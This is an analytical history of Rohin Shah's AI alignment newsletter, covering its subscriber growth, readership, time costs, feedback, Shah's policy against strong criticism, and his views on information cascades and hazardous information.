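The newsletter gained 520 of its first year's 887 new subscribers in these seven weeks. In *Ai Newsletters* (2018), Campbell listed Shah's newsletter first of five and told readers who were short of time about the highlights. She worked at CHAI, so she wasn't recommending it as an outsider.

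Shah did not publicize the newsletter after the launch. He thought it was too technical, and assumed too much knowledge of AI safety arguments, for people who came to it through general publicity. It still grew to 2,443 subscribers by April 2021, gaining about 15 a week over two years, compared with about 9 a week in the five months after Campbell's post. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the newsletter listed over 2,600 for December 2021, so growth had probably slowed by then.

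The share of subscribers who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% in 2019 to about 39% in 2021, and the share who clicked on a link fell from 10–15% to 4%. Shah wasn't too worried. He thought the keenest people had subscribed early, and that others had lost interest without unsubscribing. He was also including fewer items and explaining them more fully, which gave readers less reason to click. He couldn't explain why the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40% early in the pandemic.

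In absolute numbers, opens roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950 an issue. Clicks hardly changed, going by the percentages, from between 90 and 130 an issue in 2019 to about 100 in 2021. This could mean that people were reading the summaries instead of the papers, as Shah intended, or that the newer subscribers were mostly skimming.

### The other subscribers

Shah estimated that even if most researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. To find out who the others were, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Six were researchers with no public sign of interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Four belonged to the community concerned with such risks, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, three were other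 people interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. He couldn't easily find the remaining five. He found it very hard to tell why people had subscribed unless he already knew them.

The sample is consistent with his estimate but too small to confirm it. Six of the 25 subscribers sampled were community members or sympathetic AI researchers, which would mean about 210 of all subscribers, but the true number could easily have been between 100 and 390. Some of these people may not have worked on safety.

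One LessWrong commenter thought that people hoping to enter the field could account for most of the list. The commenter started from a yearly survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The survey got about 2,500 responses, which the commenter estimated to be between 10% and 70% of the movement, and the commenter assumed a total of 10,000 people. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, and the commenter guessed that half of these were considering a career in it. That gives 800 people, which the commenter rounded to about 1,000.

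The result depends heavily on the size of the movement, and the commenter's range allows anything from about 290 to 2,000. Shah found the estimate roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. He said there might be a large group he never met, or he and the commenter might mean different things by a career in the field.

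Shah was surprised that people outside the field found the newsletter valuable, since he relied on jargon and intuitions he didn't explain. He wondered whether they just used it to find papers, only thought they understood it, or enjoyed feeling part of an elite who could follow the jargon. The only explanation he found plausible was that it was easier to understand than he had thought. A second-year college student replied that the remark about the elite made them laugh because it might well be true of them.

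### Benefits and hours

Shah most wanted the newsletter to help researchers learn about work outside their own subfields. He also thought it could help newcomers learn without a mentor, improve the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, and make people more willing to listen to him and to CHAI. He knew so little about what other subscribers got out of it that he counted their benefit as zero.

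Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, so 52 issues took about 780, which is within his estimate of 700 to 800 for the year. He would have spent much of this time reading and summarizing papers anyway. The newsletter added 4 to 5 hours an issue at first and 8 to 10 by the end of the year. If half the issues took 4.5 extra hours and half took 9, the total is 351 extra hours, in the middle of his estimate of 300 to 400. This extra time was about as much as he had spent on his research on human biases and on the state of the world combined, including the papers, posts and talks.

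By the end of the first year, each issue took 10 to 15 hours of extra work, including the 2 to 5 hours that Ngo and Hendrycks contributed. If 100 researchers read each issue and their time was worth as much as the writers', an issue would have to save each reader six to nine minutes to make up for this work. Letting each of them safely skip one paper would probably be enough.

Shah thought that most of the newsletter's value came from getting researchers to follow more of the field, but he considered it entirely possible that it didn't do this at all. If so, only the effects on reputation would be left, and he didn't think they were worth his time. His best guess was still that the newsletter was worthwhile, because many people in the field had thanked him for it, but he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood what each of them was getting from it.

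Apart from one person at CHAI, readers commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. Shah could take the silence as a sign that he was usually right, since people on the internet like to correct mistakes, or that he was telling readers what they already believed. He thought it most likely that they hadn't known the things he told them but agreed once they read them, and he suspected that people don't learn much this way.

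A LessWrong commenter offered a more mundane explanation for the lack of feedback. Email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum, and people who read the newsletter there might not care about the paper being discussed. The commenter also felt less need to correct Shah because he avoided strong negative opinions. If other readers felt the same, Shah's policy was partly responsible for the lack of feedback. He included a short survey in his 2019 review, but two years later he was just as uncertain about the newsletter's impact.

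On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, with a small organization behind it and perhaps paid subscriptions. Shah replied that if he worked on it full-time, it would roughly double in length and people wouldn't read most of it. He thought a full-time researcher like him could do more good by doing more research than by summarizing everything. Another suggestion was that a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI might already keep a similar database internally. Shah was 95% confident that none did, because he knew people at these companies and would have expected them to talk to him first.

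### What readers reported

The comments on the 2019 review are friendly, which is to be expected because they come from people who chose to read a long post about a newsletter. One reader, who seems to have followed the research closely, said they would not have known how to find all the new papers without the newsletter. Another called the time spent on it extremely well used and particularly liked the section on other progress in AI.

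Most of the others described themselves as outsiders or beginners. The college student looked up whatever they didn't understand, and had begun to learn about the field this way. One reader understood little of the detail but wanted a general idea of the field in case they joined it in a few years. Another, also a layperson, learned most from the differences between a paper's claims and the newsletter's opinion of it. The comments are therefore better evidence for the benefits Shah had thought small or ignored than for the one he was aiming at.

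More independent praise came from Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review of AI safety research for donors, whose only financial tie to CHAI was as a donor. In the 2018 review, Larks listed the newsletter among CHAI's research and called it an excellent project. Larks found it hard enough to write one review a year and didn't know how Shah kept track of everything. In the 2019 review, Larks noted that Shah now had help and was still covering a huge number of papers in detail. In 2020, Larks wrote, "I really cannot praise these newsletters highly enough."

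Larks had read many of the same papers and could judge the amount of work better than most people. The praise doesn't show that the newsletter changed anyone's research, but the 2020 review has some evidence about Shah's reputation. Larks wrote at the end, in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first, of planning a significant donation to CHAI despite some concern that Shah, "a very strong contributor", was leaving. This judgment of Shah was presumably based on Shah's research as well as the newsletter.

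### The rule against strong criticism

From the start, Shah avoided strong criticism of particular research in the public newsletter, partly because he didn't trust his first impressions. When he had a bad first impression of a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to the authors would improve his opinion of it. He thought this would be true of any summarizer, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they put in the paper. The newsletter also probably influenced many people in the field, so he wanted to present the strongest version he could of views he disagreed with. He also didn't want to alienate anyone.

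The 90% figure is weaker support for the rule than it may seem. Authors naturally make the case for their own work, which Shah thought they tended to overrate, so hearing it may raise your opinion even if your first impression was right.

He accepted that the rule had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or give the wrong impression, which he considered a real problem. The rule also limited how strongly he could disagree in the newsletter, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. This concerned him less, because progress didn't have to happen there. He could disagree more strongly on the Alignment Forum, in private messages, in person or in the CHAI edition. He also expected to lose some readers, since arguments are more fun to read than dry summaries, and he didn't know whether that was good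 or bad.

Readers outside CHAI still couldn't tell whether a mild opinion meant that Shah had no serious objection or that he had one and left it out. But the rule did allow open disagreement with an idea. Issue #78, from December 2019, covers a question from Evan Hubinger about how to give an AI system direct access to its reward function, so that it doesn't have to learn what people want from samples of reward alone. Shah said he was skeptical and explained why at length.

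### Information cascades and hazardous information

Shah considered several ways the newsletter could do harm and thought only one, an information cascade, important enough to discuss. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all pick up the same belief from it. Each would then see that the others held it too and become much too confident, even though they had all got it from Shah.

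Shah wasn't very worried, because each issue contained so much that he doubted any single idea would stick with everyone. He thought only big ideas that he repeated often could spread this way. His best example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. That approach was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also thought researchers were unlikely to adopt a new outlook just because their colleagues had, though they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

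A LessWrong commenter thought the risk was very low because readers could see that the opinions were Shah's and not the authors', and because people in this community were unusually alert to cascades. The commenter added that it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted. Shah answered that he was only concerned about the cases in which he was wrong. He said that people accept journalists' opinions uncritically, even though those are also recognizably the journalists' own. He admitted that those people are mostly not experts, but he worried about researchers reading outside their specialties. He agreed that the community's alertness helped a lot, but wasn't confident that it was enough.

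To remedy this, the commenter proposed having several people give opinions on the same paper. The newsletter sometimes did this, but the opinions didn't always differ. In #78, the summarizer of Hubinger's question was also inclined to be skeptical. The same issue covers a post by Matthew Barnett arguing that the term "mesa optimizer" was too narrow. Shah strongly agreed, but warned readers that Barnett had written it right after talking to him, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence.

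A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the separate danger of spreading true information that could help someone do harm, and asked how Shah had handled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first released only in part. Shah pointed to the issue that covered it and said that the newsletter only discussed public documents. He acknowledged that someone might publish something they shouldn't and that the newsletter might bring it to more people, but he expected this to be rare and wanted to deal with it at his own discretion. The commenter was less sure that it would be rare, and thought the newsletter might be many subscribers' main source of alignment research.

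Shah agreed that the newsletter greatly amplified what it covered among safety researchers. He thought it had much less effect on everyone else, and he worried most about hazardous information spreading outside the safety community. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that at most 200 of his 889 subscribers were safety or policy researchers. The better defense is probably that everything in the newsletter was already public.

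Shah's case against cascades became weaker as the newsletter changed. In 2019 he had relied on the amount of material and on the fact that only frequently repeated ideas could spread. By 2021 he was covering fewer articles, choosing them partly because they fit his own views, and writing most of the summaries himself again. Readers would therefore see the same few big ideas more often. The rule against strong criticism didn't help, because papers could still be left out. There is no clear evidence that a cascade happened, but Shah's evidence against one, the survival of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky approach, came from before most of these changes.

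Shah did tell readers about the change in selection, and he recommended Larks's reviews, which covered much that he had missed. In *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, issue #130, he called the 2020 review a "stark demonstration" of how much work the newsletter left out. He had said the same of the previous year's review. But the reviews came out only once a year, and they were so long that Larks advised against reading them from start to finish.
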